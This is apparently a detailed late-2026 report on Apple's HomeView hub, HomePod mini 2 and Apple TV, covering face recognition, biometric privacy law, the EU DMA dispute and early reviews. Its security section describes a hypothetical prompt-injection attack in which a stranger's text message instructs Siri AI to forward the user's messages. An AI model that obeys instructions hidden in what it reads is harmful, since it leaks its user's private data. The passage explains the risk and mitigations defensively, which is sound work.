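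**Two people stand in view.** Anna's husband Ben is next to her when she asks. The camera can identify both of them but can't easily tell which one spoke, so HomeView has to identify the speaker by voice. If it can't, it should ask the speaker to come closer and repeat the question. If it can, Anna gets the right answer, and Ben hears it too.

The screen is a harder problem, because Anna and Ben may walk up together without saying anything. HomeView could show Anna's Home Screen, show Ben's, or stay on the household screen. The household screen is the safest choice, since the other person would see anything personal. It is unclear which HomeView does.

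**The iPhone is away from home.** Anna has left her phone at the office. HomeView can't find it on the Wi-Fi, so it treats her much as it treats Tom, even if it has recognised her face for weeks. The message is also on that phone, several miles away. A registered iPad that she has just unlocked at home would work in place of the phone.

The riskiest case is the reverse, when Anna has just used her phone upstairs and then gone to shower. The phone is at home and recently unlocked, so it meets both conditions even though Anna is not near HomeView. Only the camera and voice matching then protect her messages.

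### Mistakes and relatives

Apple says the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone with Face ID is less than one in a million. It warns that a false match is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, whose faces are still developing. HomeView has to tell these people apart without the depth map that Face ID uses.

Even a small error rate would be noticeable in a busy house. If each member of a family of four came into view 25 times a day and HomeView identified them correctly 99.9% of the time (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would make 100 identifications a day and get one wrong about every ten days. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as showing one child the other's reminders, but one might show a teenager their parents' messages about getting divorced.

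The phone requirement prevents some of these mistakes, since HomeView shouldn't open the profile of someone who is out. It helps least in the evening, when everyone is home with a recently unlocked phone and the family is likely to use a kitchen screen most.

Even when HomeView recognises someone correctly, other people in the room may see or hear that person's information. HomeView reads answers aloud, and its bright screen is fixed in place, whereas a phone's owner can turn its small screen away. People probably shouldn't ask HomeView about messages they wouldn't want others in the room to hear.

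Apple's presumption that a home is a safe space suits a couple with young children fairly well and flatmates less well, but it can fail badly for someone who lives with a controlling partner. That partner may have hours to experiment with photographs and voice recordings, and may have set up HomeView. Someone living with such a partner would be safer leaving Personal Content off and reading their messages on their phone.

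### Children and guests

A young child without a phone or tablet can't have a recognised profile, because HomeView needs a registered device for each person, but the child can still use it as a guest. This is reasonable for privacy, but it gives the least personal version to the people who most depend on a shared screen. Some buyers will prefer this. One reader commenting on MacRumors' August report wanted guests and children to control the lights without "having to register biometrics".

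HomeView still has to examine guests' faces, because it can only identify Tom as a stranger by comparing his face with the ones it has stored. Apple says the exclave discards his picture immediately afterwards, which is much better than keeping it, but Tom never agreed to the comparison and may not know it happened. A considerate host could tell visitors about the camera.

### Biometric privacy laws

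The best-known US law on this subject is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting their face scan or voiceprint, and it lets people sue if the company doesn't.

Apple won a case under this law in 2022, when an Illinois appellate court ruled in *Barnett v. Apple* that Face ID didn't violate it, because the data stayed in the device's Secure Enclave. Forkast's *apples home hub and the ambient biometric trap*, written before the launch, argued that this precedent might not protect a home hub. It said the product resembled the face recognition that had already caused legal trouble for Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest, and that legal scrutiny of sensing itself was increasing.

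The owner of an iPhone chooses to set up Face ID and is usually the only person who uses it. HomeView may examine the face of a babysitter, a plumber or a neighbour's child, none of whom has explicitly agreed. Apple can reply that it never collects these faces, because HomeView processes them in a sealed compartment and then discards them. That defence looks stronger than it would if Apple kept visitors' faces on its servers. But a ruling about a personal phone doesn't settle the question for a shared camera, so a lawsuit over HomeView wouldn't be surprising.

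In *Learn about familiar face detection*, Google tells owners of Nest cameras to check their local privacy laws before saving anyone's face and to get the person's permission where the law requires it. Google's system also uses clues such as body size and clothing colour when it can't see a face.

### Attacks on the device

The exclaves offer good protection against a hacker secretly watching the family, a long-standing fear about home cameras. An attacker who took over HomeView's main software would still have to get video out of an exclave, and the light should come on as soon as full video started. The protection is weaker during a FaceTime call because the light is already on and the main software is already receiving the video, so a hacked HomeView could copy the call without any visible sign.

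Exclaves can't stop prompt injection, an attack made through ordinary text. Willison (2025) suspected Apple was worried about this attack when it delayed the earlier Siri. Anyone with Anna's phone number can text her, so Siri AI may read a stranger's words whenever it searches her messages.

A stranger could send Anna a text containing a hidden instruction to forward her latest messages to another number. When Anna later asks HomeView about her weekend plans, Siri AI might read that text along with Leila's and follow the instruction. This could happen even if HomeView recognised Anna correctly and her phone met every condition. The same attack could work on an iPhone, but in a home the tools may also include lights, cameras and door locks.

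This example is hypothetical, but Willison had been warning about the problem since 2023 and still considered it unsolved in March 2025. Apple can make such an attack much harder by requiring confirmation before Siri AI sends a message or unlocks a door. Households can also limit the damage by requiring a PIN or a key for the front door and turning on Personal Content only for the people who will use it.

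## HomePod mini 2 and Apple TV 4K, sold before Siri AI was ready

The HomePod mini 2 went on sale on October 30, 2026, two weeks before HomeView. Apple had made Siri AI one of the speaker's main selling points, but it shipped with the old Siri, and in early December only people running test software could use Siri AI on it. The new Apple TV 4K followed on November 13, and its buyers waited much less time for Siri AI, if they waited at all.

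### A small speaker with a faster chip

Apart from its colours, the HomePod mini 2 looks the same as the original from 2020. It has the same full-range driver and two passive radiators, but three microphones instead of four. The main change, according to MacRumors' *HomePod mini 2*, is the S10 chip, which was first used in the Apple Watch Series 10 and replaces the much older S5. The chip analyses music as it plays and adjusts the loudness, the range between quiet and loud passages, and the movement of the driver and radiators.

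In its press release, Apple promised "rich sound" but did not say the speaker sounded better than the original. MacRumors reported on November 4 that a few early reviewers thought it did. The speaker parts are the same, so any improvement probably comes from the chip's processing. These few reviews are weak evidence, and owners of the first model may not hear enough difference to replace it.

The speaker is also a home hub. It can control Matter accessories and act as a Thread border router, and its temperature and humidity sensors can trigger automations. It can also send an alert when it detects the sound of a smoke alarm, and analyse video from compatible security cameras before encrypting it and uploading it to iCloud. HomeView has many of the same functions, so a family that already owns a HomeView mainly gains a backup hub and a second set of sensors in another room.

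Apple charges $149 for the HomePod mini 2. The original cost $99 until June 2026, when Apple raised its price to $129. The small HomePod has become 50% more expensive in five months.

### A TV box with microphones

The new Apple TV 4K is the same size and shape as the 2022 model. Its A19 chip is up to 50% faster than the old A15, with up to twice the graphics speed, according to Apple (2026). This should make menus smoother and help with games. The chip also has a dedicated decoder for AV1, a format for streaming high-quality video with less data.

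The more important change for the home is a set of three microphones that can pick up a voice from across the room. Earlier boxes had none, so people had to hold down a button on the remote or use another device to talk to Siri. The new box uses echo cancellation to respond to "Hey Siri" while a film is playing. Since the film's sound comes from the box, software can subtract it from what the microphones pick up, which leaves mostly the person's voice.

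People can also connect four HomePods to the new Apple TV 4K for surround sound, two in front and two behind. The speakers and the Apple TV detect where each speaker is and adjust its volume and timing. Sound takes about three milliseconds to travel one metre, so the nearest speaker has to play slightly late. The system works with the HomePod mini 2 and the second-generation HomePod, as long as each pair matches. Apple doesn't list the original HomePod mini for this setup. The Apple TV and four speakers cost $895 with the HomePod mini 2 or $1,695 with the second-generation HomePod.

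As a hub, the Apple TV shows doorbell notifications and several camera feeds, runs automations and supports Thread. The new remote has Find My, so an iPhone can guide its owner to it. Apple sells the remote separately for $59, and it works with the last several generations of Apple TV.

### Did the price double?

The new Apple TV cost $299, as Reuters and MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils $299 next-gen Apple TV 4K* (2026) both reported. Reuters said this was more than double its predecessor's price, but that depends on the date of the comparison, because Apple had already raised the old model's price in June.

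| 2022 model | Price before June 2026 | Price after June 2026 | Increase to $299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB, Wi-Fi only | $129 | $199 | 132% from the first price, 50% from the second |
| 128 GB, with Ethernet and Thread | $149 | $249 | 101% from the first price, 20% from the second |

The earlier prices come from Yanko Design's *Apple TV 4K Is Coming September 9*, which got the launch date wrong but gives the same June prices as MacRumors. Apple blamed the June increase on a memory chip shortage. Because of that increase, Reuters' comparison is right for most of the old model's life, but not for the period just before the launch.

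Apple now sells one version of the Apple TV 4K, with 128 GB of storage, Ethernet and Thread. It costs $50 more than the similar 2022 model. Someone who only wants to stream films and would have bought the cheapest box now pays $100 more.

### The promise and the fine print

Apple put Siri AI in the title of its Apple TV announcement, which described the box as "supercharged by Siri AI". In one example, a viewer asks which Apple TV shows won Emmys this year and gets a screen of posters. During a show, the viewer can ask where it was filmed or whether it is suitable for a 15-year-old, and the answer appears in a small panel over the picture.

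Another example, "Play the show Alinda recommended", is similar to the podcast request that Apple promised in June 2024. This request depends on personal context, so it is harder than the question about the Emmys. Federico Viticci's iPhone tests suggest that Siri is more likely to fail if Alinda's message is old.

Siri AI was just as prominent in the marketing of the HomePod mini 2. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won’t have Siri AI at launch*, called Siri AI "a major tentpole feature" but found in the fine print of Apple's website and press release that it would come in "a future software update". MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026) also quotes "available later", and neither phrase gives a date.

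Apple disclosed the delay the day it started taking orders, and news sites reported it within hours. Steele (2026), in *Apple updates the HomePod mini with more audio features and new colors*, mentioned it in the summary at the top of the launch story. Buyers therefore had better information than the people who bought an iPhone 16 for the personal Siri in 2024. Still, a shopper who read only the large print could easily have expected the devices to come with Siri AI.

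### Which devices get Siri AI

The launch left people unsure about the older devices. One report briefly claimed that the original HomePod mini would get Siri AI, but Apple then confirmed that it would not (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini*). The table shows the situation as of early December 2026.

| Device | Siri AI? | When | What it needs nearby |
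|---|---|---|---|
| HomeView | Yes, in beta | From its launch in November 2026 | An iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence for personal context |
| Apple TV 4K (2026) | Yes | November 2026 | An iPhone with Apple Intelligence for personal context |
| Apple TV 4K (2022) | Yes | November 2026, with tvOS 27.2.1 | The same |
| Apple TVs from before 2022 | Unclear | – | – |
| HomePod mini 2 | Yes | Developer beta on November 30; general release expected in December | An iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence to turn it on, and for personal context |
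| HomePod mini (2020) | No | – | – |
| HomePod, second generation (2023) | Apparently not | – | – |
| HomePod, first generation (2018) | Apparently not | – | – |

Apple has reportedly confirmed only that the original HomePod mini won't get Siri AI. Christoffel describes Siri AI as exclusive to the HomePod mini 2, which would also rule out both full-size HomePods. Excluding the 2023 HomePod would be surprising, since it still costs $349, more than twice as much as the HomePod mini 2.

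The entry for the older Apple TVs relies on MacRumors' buying guide *Apple TV*, which reports that tvOS 27.2.1 brought Siri AI to "older Apple TV models" but names only the 2022 model. The guide recommends that model to people who want something cheaper. It has no microphones, so owners have to talk to Siri through the remote.

### The reasons for the limits

All the home devices need a phone or tablet for personal context, most likely because the messages and their searchable index are stored there. The old Siri works similarly. Apple says on its product page that the HomePod mini uses the owner's iPhone for requests such as reading out messages or notes, so that Apple doesn't see them.

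*Siri-Update* (Schock, 2026), a German article produced with AI tools, instead attributes the HomePod mini 2's need for a phone to the speaker having only 2 GB of memory. The article cites Apple for the requirement but not for this explanation. Memory can't be the whole reason, because HomeView and the new Apple TV have much more powerful chips and also need a phone for personal requests.

The speaker probably has too little memory to run Apple's AI models itself. The smallest one has 3 billion parameters. If each parameter took up four bits, a common level of compression, the model would fill 1.5 GB of the speaker's 2 GB of memory, leaving little for playing music and other tasks. This is a rough estimate, but it fits MacRumors' statement that the speaker needs a connected device "for processing power".

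MacRumors also reports that people without a suitable phone can ask general questions once Siri AI is on. Apple's servers presumably answer those, while the phone helps with personal ones.

Some families may not expect the requirement for turning on Siri AI. The owner of the home in Apple's Home app, usually whoever set it up, needs an iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence. Suppose a father set up the home years ago and still has an iPhone 13, while his daughter has a new iPhone. Her phone can run Siri AI, but she can't use it to turn the feature on for the kitchen speaker. If her father buys an iPhone with Apple Intelligence, he can turn it on, and the whole family can then ask the speaker general questions, including people with old phones or none.

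It is harder to explain why the original HomePod mini can't have Siri AI. The 2022 Apple TV gets Siri AI with an A15, the chip in the iPhone 13, which can't run Siri AI. Apple therefore doesn't require a home device to be powerful enough to run the models, so a slow S5 chip wouldn't by itself explain the mini's exclusion. The mini already sends requests to Apple's servers for the old Siri, and in principle it could do the same for the new one. It may lack the memory for the new software, or Apple may have decided that updating a six-year-old speaker was not worth the work. Apple also has a commercial reason to keep the feature for the model it is trying to sell.

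On the HomePod mini 2, Siri AI will at first work only in English and only in eight countries: South Africa and the seven where Apple launched HomeView. Apple sells the speaker in other countries too, and Schock warns German buyers that Germany is not on the list. Apple also sets daily limits on server features but has not published them. These limits could matter more on a shared speaker than on a phone if a whole family draws on one allowance, but it is unclear how Apple will count requests.

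### What buyers have had since October 30

The first HomePod mini 2 speakers came with software version 27.2 and the old Siri. Apple's product page for Malaysia, which is not among the eight countries, gives a fair idea of what that assistant does. It can play pop hits in the bedroom, text a friend that the user is about to leave, give the travel time to the airport, and control the lights. It can also tell up to six family members apart by voice. This may be enough for someone who wants a speaker for music, timers and the smart home, but the original HomePod mini does most of it too.

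The next update, 27.2.1, still did not bring Siri AI to the speaker in mid-November, but the Apple TV version extended it to older models. The new Apple TV therefore almost certainly had Siri AI by then, though it is less clear whether the feature worked on launch day.

Siri AI reached the HomePod mini 2 on November 30, a month after the first deliveries, but only in the third beta of version 27.3. AppleInsider's *HomePod mini 2 gets Siri AI, iPhone Duo face unlocks explained* (2026) reports that developers could use it with a paired iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence. They had to install test software on the speaker and the phone, then turn on a new switch in the Home app.

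Some headlines made the Siri AI beta sound like a finished release. *Apple's HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI* (Morgan, 2026) explained below the headline that people needed the beta updates. *HomePod mini 2's biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta* (Pandey, 2026) gave December as the expected general release. Schock advised owners not to install test software on their speakers just to get Siri AI a little sooner.

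## Why HomeView is not sold in the European Union

Apple gave its reason in its launch announcement: "Siri AI is currently unavailable in iOS in the EU." Apple blames this on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest digital platforms to open certain functions to competitors. The European Commission, which enforces the law, says the decision was Apple's alone.

### What HomeView needs from an iPhone

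Although HomeView has its own software, its reliance on iPhones and iPads partly explains why it isn't sold in the EU. La Rocco reports in *Smart-Home-Zentrale* that owners need a compatible iPhone or iPad to set HomeView up and to use it with several people. HomeView also relies on a phone or tablet for personal context. iPhones in the EU have Apple Intelligence but not Siri AI, so a family there would presumably lose personal answers.

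In *Welcome Apple HomeView*, the German blogger Olma (2026) took one of Apple's footnotes to mean that HomeView doesn't work at all without Apple Intelligence and Siri AI. That seems too strong, since people without a suitable phone can still ask Siri AI general questions and control accessories.

### Where Apple sells it

Apple started selling HomeView on November 13 in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, India and Singapore, according to *Apple HomeView ist ab heute erhältlich* (Schock, 2026). Apple has not announced a price in euros. *Apple launches $299 HomeView hub alongside new smart home range* (Constantin, 2026) counts eight markets because it includes South Africa, where authorised resellers take the orders.

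English is widely used in all eight countries, and it was the only language Siri AI supported on HomeView at first. Switzerland and Japan, which are outside the EU, are not on the list either. Germany and France might therefore have had to wait for HomeView even without the dispute. The DMA more clearly explains the absence of Ireland and Malta, which are in the EU and have English as an official language.

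### How the law applies to Siri

The DMA covers only certain services of companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". These services have a large effect on the EU market, businesses depend on them to reach customers, and their position is hard to challenge. Apple's designated services are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The operating systems of the Mac and the Vision Pro are not designated, so Apple can offer Siri AI on both in the EU without the same obligations. HomeView's software is not designated either.

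Article 6(7) of the law, the provision at issue, requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the same operating system features that its own products use. For example, if Siri AI can search a user's messages and send an email from an iPhone app, OpenAI should be able to give ChatGPT equivalent abilities on the iPhone, provided the user consents.

The duty has an exception. According to the European Commission, a gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its operating system, hardware and software features, but they must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must justify them. The Commission's summary mentions system integrity but not user privacy, one of Apple's main concerns. A hacked assistant threatens both, but Apple may find it harder to use the exception against an assistant that works as intended and collects a lot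 of data.

In March 2025, the Commission adopted two decisions specifying what Apple must do under Article 6(7). The first covers nine features that connect iPhones to other devices, including notifications on smartwatches, automatic switching of headphones between devices, and alternatives to AirDrop and AirPlay, with deadlines from 2025 to June 2027. The second sets rules for how Apple handles developers' requests. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and at most 24 months to deliver the result, according to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*.

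None of the nine features is a voice assistant, so these decisions don't directly block Siri AI. The obstacle is the general duty in Article 6(7), which, as the Commission applies it to Siri, requires Apple to give competing assistants equivalent access when it launches Siri AI on iPhones. Similarly, the 2025 decision on requests requires Apple, when it improves one of its own solutions, to offer the improvement to other companies at the same time.

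Apple would take a considerable risk if it launched Siri AI first and argued afterwards. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DMA, which for Apple would be more than $40 billion, and up to 20% for repeated infringements. But the Commission can't use these fines to make Apple launch Siri AI, because the law doesn't require a company to offer any particular product.

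### The dispute since June

Apple already opposed the DMA and in September 2025 asked the EU to repeal and replace it (Apple, 2025). If the EU kept the law, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce it and to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity agencies in decisions that affected their areas.

On June 8, 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get the assistant with that year's software. In Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Craig Federighi blamed regulators for a "refusal to engage constructively" on privacy and security, and gave no launch date. Apple also said Siri AI would not be available on the Apple Watch in the EU, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.

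The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day. "Absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU," he told reporters (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He compared the Commission to a police officer who can't exempt a driver from the speed limit.

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter by video with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). The call did not lead to an announced agreement. Apple released iOS 27 in September without Siri AI for iPhones in the EU. Cook became executive chairman that month, a job that includes dealing with policymakers.

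Apple's tone had softened by the HomeView launch on October 13. It said it was "working constructively with the EU", wording close to what Federighi had used in June to criticise the regulators. Apple still gave no timeline, as MacRumors' *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union* (2026) pointed out.

mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026) took some hope from the new wording and guessed that Siri AI would reach the EU with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027. Apple Intelligence had followed a similar schedule, arriving there with iOS 18.4. One precedent is thin evidence, especially as Siri AI has much wider access to other apps.

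Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones when HomeView went on sale in November. The two sides do not appear to have reached an agreement or gone to court over Siri AI by early December.

### Apple's case

Apple argues that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would give any virtual assistant direct access to people's private data and control over their other apps. Apple says an assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what it was doing. It also says that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to change files and account settings.

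Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, can work on any assistant that reads messages. An attacker has more chances to find a weak assistant on a phone with five than on a phone with one. A competitor might also send personal text to ordinary servers that keep it, whereas Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to delete it.

But the same attack could work on Siri AI, so the risk doesn't by itself justify giving Apple access and refusing it to everyone else. In the EU, Apple also offers Siri AI on the Mac, where users can already let other companies' software read their files and control apps. This weakens Apple's argument but doesn't refute it, because many people keep more sensitive information on their phones and iOS has always been stricter than macOS.

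Apple says it proposed software called Trusted System Agent, which would sit between an assistant and the iPhone so that competitors could use the same features as Siri AI without direct access to the data. Apple planned to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the software gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal the company made.

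### The Commission's case

The Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law and instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Regnier also said that Apple couldn't develop a solution that met the EU's own essential privacy and security standards, according to *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

Apple and the Commission are probably describing the same plan. Apple saw it as a careful introduction of a new security system, while the Commission saw that Siri AI would be the only assistant with full access to iPhones for much of 18 months. People might get used to Siri AI and never try another assistant. The DMA is supposed to prevent this kind of advantage before it becomes permanent. Regnier also reminded reporters that Google's technology powers Siri AI, so the delay would have helped two gatekeepers.

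Apple has published too little about Trusted System Agent for outsiders to judge whether the finished system would have met the law's requirements. The disagreement over timing is easier to judge, and the Commission's reading on that point fits the law's aim of equal access.

The Commission is right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, but the law sets a burdensome condition for launching it. Without that condition, Apple would very likely have offered it in the EU. Apple could also meet the condition by opening the features to competitors, or wait to launch until its intermediary was ready. It is fair to say that the law contributed to the delay and that Apple chose the delay over the other options.

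Some critics think Apple also wanted the delay to be noticed. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the unusually sharp press release more remarkable than the delay itself and saw it as an early attempt to blame Brussels. Apple had already called for the law's repeal, and the law will be less popular if Europeans associate it with missing features. This gives Apple a motive, but it doesn't show that its security concerns are insincere.

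Markeviciute (2026), in a commentary published with Euronews, wrote that the delay had turned the DMA from a debate among Brussels insiders into a consumer issue, and asked what measurable benefits the law had produced. The Commission's best example of a benefit is the screen that lets iPhone owners choose a browser. Mozilla reported that use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after Apple introduced the screen. This is a clear gain for one competitor, but people waiting for Siri AI may not think it justifies the delay.

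### What happened with Google

The Commission has already addressed the same problem on Android. It opened proceedings on January 27, 2026, and on July 16 adopted a binding decision on 11 Android features that AI assistants need, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. These features include voice activation, information about what is happening on the device, actions across apps and access to AI models on the phone. Google must make most of the changes in Android 18 by August 1, 2027, btw.media reported.

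This decision doesn't bind Apple, but it suggests what the Commission might accept. The final version allows Google to certify competing assistants before they can use five restricted features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes this as markedly more flexible than the April draft and says it gives Google back some discretion. Because vetting other assistants is a real safeguard, Apple's claim that the Commission wants access "without the essential protections" has looked weaker since July, though it may have been fairer in June, when Apple made it and only the stricter draft existed.

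Apple could point out that the Google decision allows a little over a year to open Android and lets Gemini stay on phones in the meantime, while Apple asked for 18 months and was given none. The cases differ because Gemini was already on Android phones and Google now has binding instructions and a deadline, whereas Apple wanted to introduce a new product first and open it later on its own schedule.

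The Commission could open similar proceedings for Siri. It has six months to complete them, so if it had started in early December 2026, a decision would have been due around June 2027. Apple could release Siri AI sooner if it and the Commission agreed on a certification system and a shorter timetable. This seems the most likely resolution, since Apple says it wants to vet access and the Commission has already let Google do so.

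### Apple's own design

Olma thought Apple was right not to sell a version of HomeView with most of its abilities removed. But he also said the problem was "by design", because Apple had chosen a software architecture that effectively prevented it from selling its own hardware in the European Union.

Apple chose to make HomeView depend on Siri AI and to have Siri AI get personal information from an iPhone. It could have sold Europeans a simpler HomeView with the old Siri, as it does with the HomePod mini 2. It could perhaps also have offered Siri AI for general questions only, since the DMA list doesn't include HomeView's software.

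La Rocco suggests that HomeView doesn't seem to make sense to Apple without Siri AI. Apple reportedly refused to launch the hub anywhere with the old Siri in 2025, so its position in the EU is at least consistent. A $299 display with an outdated assistant could also have got poor reviews and damaged the product's reputation before the full version arrived.

Even if the two sides settled the question of assistants, HomeView might have a second problem under the DMA. Article 6(7) covers access for other companies' hardware as well as their software. If Apple let HomeView connect to family members' iPhones in the EU, Amazon could ask for the same connection for its Echo Show displays. That request would be difficult because another company's shared screen would then show people's private messages. Apple hasn't publicly given this as a reason for not selling HomeView in the EU.

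### Is this a first?

AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) reported that the EU's clash with Apple was affecting the company's hardware for the first time. This is broadly right if it means that HomeView is the first whole device that Apple, blaming the dispute, has refused to sell in the EU. Before HomeView, Apple sold its devices there but left out the affected features. For example, the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale in the EU in September without Siri AI.

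Constantin considers that phone an earlier case of Europeans being worse off because of the dispute, and notes that its EU version also had a smaller battery. She doesn't explain how the DMA could have caused this, so the battery is weak evidence against AppleInsider's claim.

Apple has limited the launch of a home product before. The original HomePod launched in only three countries in 2018. HomeView's launch is limited for a different reason, and this time the wait depends on negotiations with a regulator.

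### What people in the EU can buy

Apple still sells its other devices in the EU, but Siri AI works on few of them:

| Device | On sale in the EU? | Siri AI in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Mac and Vision Pro | Yes | Yes |
| iPhone and iPad | Yes | No |
| Apple Watch | Yes | No, according to Apple's June statement |
| HomePod mini 2 | Yes | No |
| Apple TV 4K | Yes | Apparently not |
| HomeView | No | – |

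Constantin says the smart-home accessories from LG and Schneider Electric are still coming. She points out that Schneider, a French company, is making wall mounts for a device that Apple doesn't sell in France.

The DMA restricts gatekeepers rather than shoppers, so people in the EU can buy a HomeView abroad and bring it home. Someone in Dublin could buy one in Belfast, for example. Someone in Germany ordering one from the United States would normally owe 19% import VAT, which would raise the price from $299 to about $356 before shipping and any other charges.

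An imported HomeView may not work fully in the EU, though. The owner needs an iPhone or iPad to set it up, and it is unclear whether Apple allows setup with an EU account or which Siri features would then work. Personal answers are the least likely to work, because the owner's iPhone has no Siri AI. Repairs could also be harder where Apple doesn't sell the product.

A household that mainly wants a control panel can put an iPad on a stand, open Apple's Home app and use a HomePod mini or Apple TV as the hub. This setup doesn't recognise family members as they walk up, but it can control the same lights and locks, and Apple supports it in the EU.

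## Reviews and software fixes since November 13

Reviewers published their first tests of HomeView on November 12, the day before it went on sale. Most liked the screen, sound and home controls, but several found Siri AI slow or unreliable. Buyers' complaints over the next few days were harsher. Apple released two updates by December 2, but neither appears to contain the Siri fix it had promised for December.

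### Who tested it, and for how long

Most early reviewers used HomeView for about a week. In *HomeView review*, Snell (2026) describes putting the tabletop model on his kitchen bar, where he had used Amazon and Google displays for years. He returned the Amazon display long ago, and the Google one is now in his recycling pile. He is keeping HomeView, though he calls it "far from perfect".

In TechRadar's *I lived with two Apple HomeViews for 8 days*, Jacob Krol called HomeView "a strong start." Horaczek (2026) kept the tabletop model on a kitchen counter for about a week and thought it was an easy addition for people already committed to Apple's products, according to *Apple HomeView smart home hub review*. Wilmot's (2026) *Apple HomeView review* was the most positive and gave HomeView the British magazine T3's Platinum Award.

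Mike Prospero was disappointed after a week with HomeView and an Amazon smart display, writing in Tom's Guide's *Apple HomeView review* that he kept wanting features HomeView didn't have. Joanna Stern, who had interviewed Apple's executives about the Siri delay in 2025, put HomeView at the centre of her household for a week. She reviewed it in her own publication, New Things, and in a video, and liked the device but not the assistant. Slashdot's *Siri Glitches Ruin Reviewer's Test of Apple's New 'HomeView' Smart Speaker* (2026) includes much of the video's dialogue.

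John Gruber also had HomeView for a week. He wrote that once he, his wife and his son had set it up to recognise them, their reaction was "Well, now what?" *HomeView Reviews* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him and many other early users.

These reviewers almost certainly used slightly older software than the first buyers. Apple released a second build of version 27.2 on November 12, as MacRumors reported a few hours after the first reviews appeared. The new build could have made some of the reviewers' criticism out of date, but buyers soon reported many of the same faults after installing it.

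### Screen and sound

Even reviewers who disliked HomeView praised its hardware. Snell found the 7-inch screen "a pleasure to touch and tilt", and Horaczek said HomeView made a smart display he had owned for years look ancient.

Krol called the tabletop model's sound surprisingly powerful, Wilmot was impressed by it, and Stern thought the speakers sounded good. Prospero listed good audio among his few reasons to buy HomeView. These are opinions, not measurements, but the critics agree on this while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The praise may not apply to the wall model, which has no woofer.

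Prospero's main complaint about the hardware was that HomeView has no physical button to turn off the camera or microphones. Stern liked that the screen showed no ads.

### Display faces

Snell's favourite face was the simplest, a shuffled selection from his photo library. He found it delightful to walk into the kitchen and see a picture of his family.

The more complex faces frustrated Snell, who wanted more choice about what to put on a face and where to put it. He was often baffled about which parts he could change. HomeView can show widgets from an iPhone, but only in the small square size. It has surprisingly few digital clocks, and on some faces an owner who deletes the clock can't add it back. Prospero also listed limited customisation as a weakness.

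Snell thinks the cause is that Apple assembled the software from its other products. The faces resemble those on the Apple Watch, some apps feel as if they came from an iPad or an Apple TV, and others come through CarPlay, so users can't assume that one part works like another. The software also has smaller gaps. Benjamin Mayo, another early user quoted by Tsai, could select text but couldn't do anything with it. Gruber concluded that the software "lacks cohesion and vision and polish".

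### Controlling the home

Reviewers generally liked HomeView as a control panel. Wilmot called its connection with Apple Home excellent, and Krol found the controls seamless. Stern has a smart lock, a garage door opener and motorised shades, plus a small computer that lets Siri control Ring and Nest devices that don't support Apple Home. She found that HomeView controlled the house well, except for opening doors by voice.

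Snell found that Home Modular, the face Apple designed for controlling a home, could turn on his dimmable lights only at full brightness. To dim one, he had to open the Home app, select the light and swipe down, which takes about as many steps as using a phone. Home Modular can show buttons for scenes, so a scene that sets the light to 30% should get around the problem, but the owner has to create one for each brightness.

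HomeView controls only devices that Apple Home supports. Horaczek advised people whose cameras, locks or sensors don't work with Apple Home to plan their upgrades before buying HomeView. Those upgrades could cost more than the display.

### Speed

HomeView responds quickly to touch. Snell called it "fast and responsive", unlike the Amazon and Google displays he had used. In *HomeView Reviews Are In, and Apple Promises a December Siri Fix*, Qureshi (2026) summarised The Verge's test and reported very little delay when people controlled accessories.

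Voice requests can take much longer. Krol liked Siri AI but listed slow responses as a reason not to buy. Mario Guzmán, quoted by Tsai, found Siri AI on HomeView noticeably slower than the old Siri on his HomePod. He often sets several timers while cooking, and HomeView felt stuck each time. Stern's young son asked it "What's 10 times 40?" and waited three minutes for the answer.

The delay probably comes from the steps around the calculation, such as recognising the speaker, contacting the iPhone, deciding where to run the request and waiting for a server. The A18 chip is an unlikely cause, because a phone with the same chip can multiply 10 by 40 instantly and HomeView's screen stays responsive. Apple hasn't explained the delay.

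### What Siri AI did with real requests

In her best-known test, Stern asked HomeView to open her garage door. Siri AI said it couldn't help with that "on this device" and told her to use the Home app. She pointed out that HomeView has the Home app and asked again, then tried using the full name of the garage opener. Siri AI refused both times.

Apple told Stern that it had deliberately made HomeView open doors only when a person tapped the screen, because somebody outside could shout a command through a window. Stern didn't think this made sense for a device that could recognise her face and show information from her phone.

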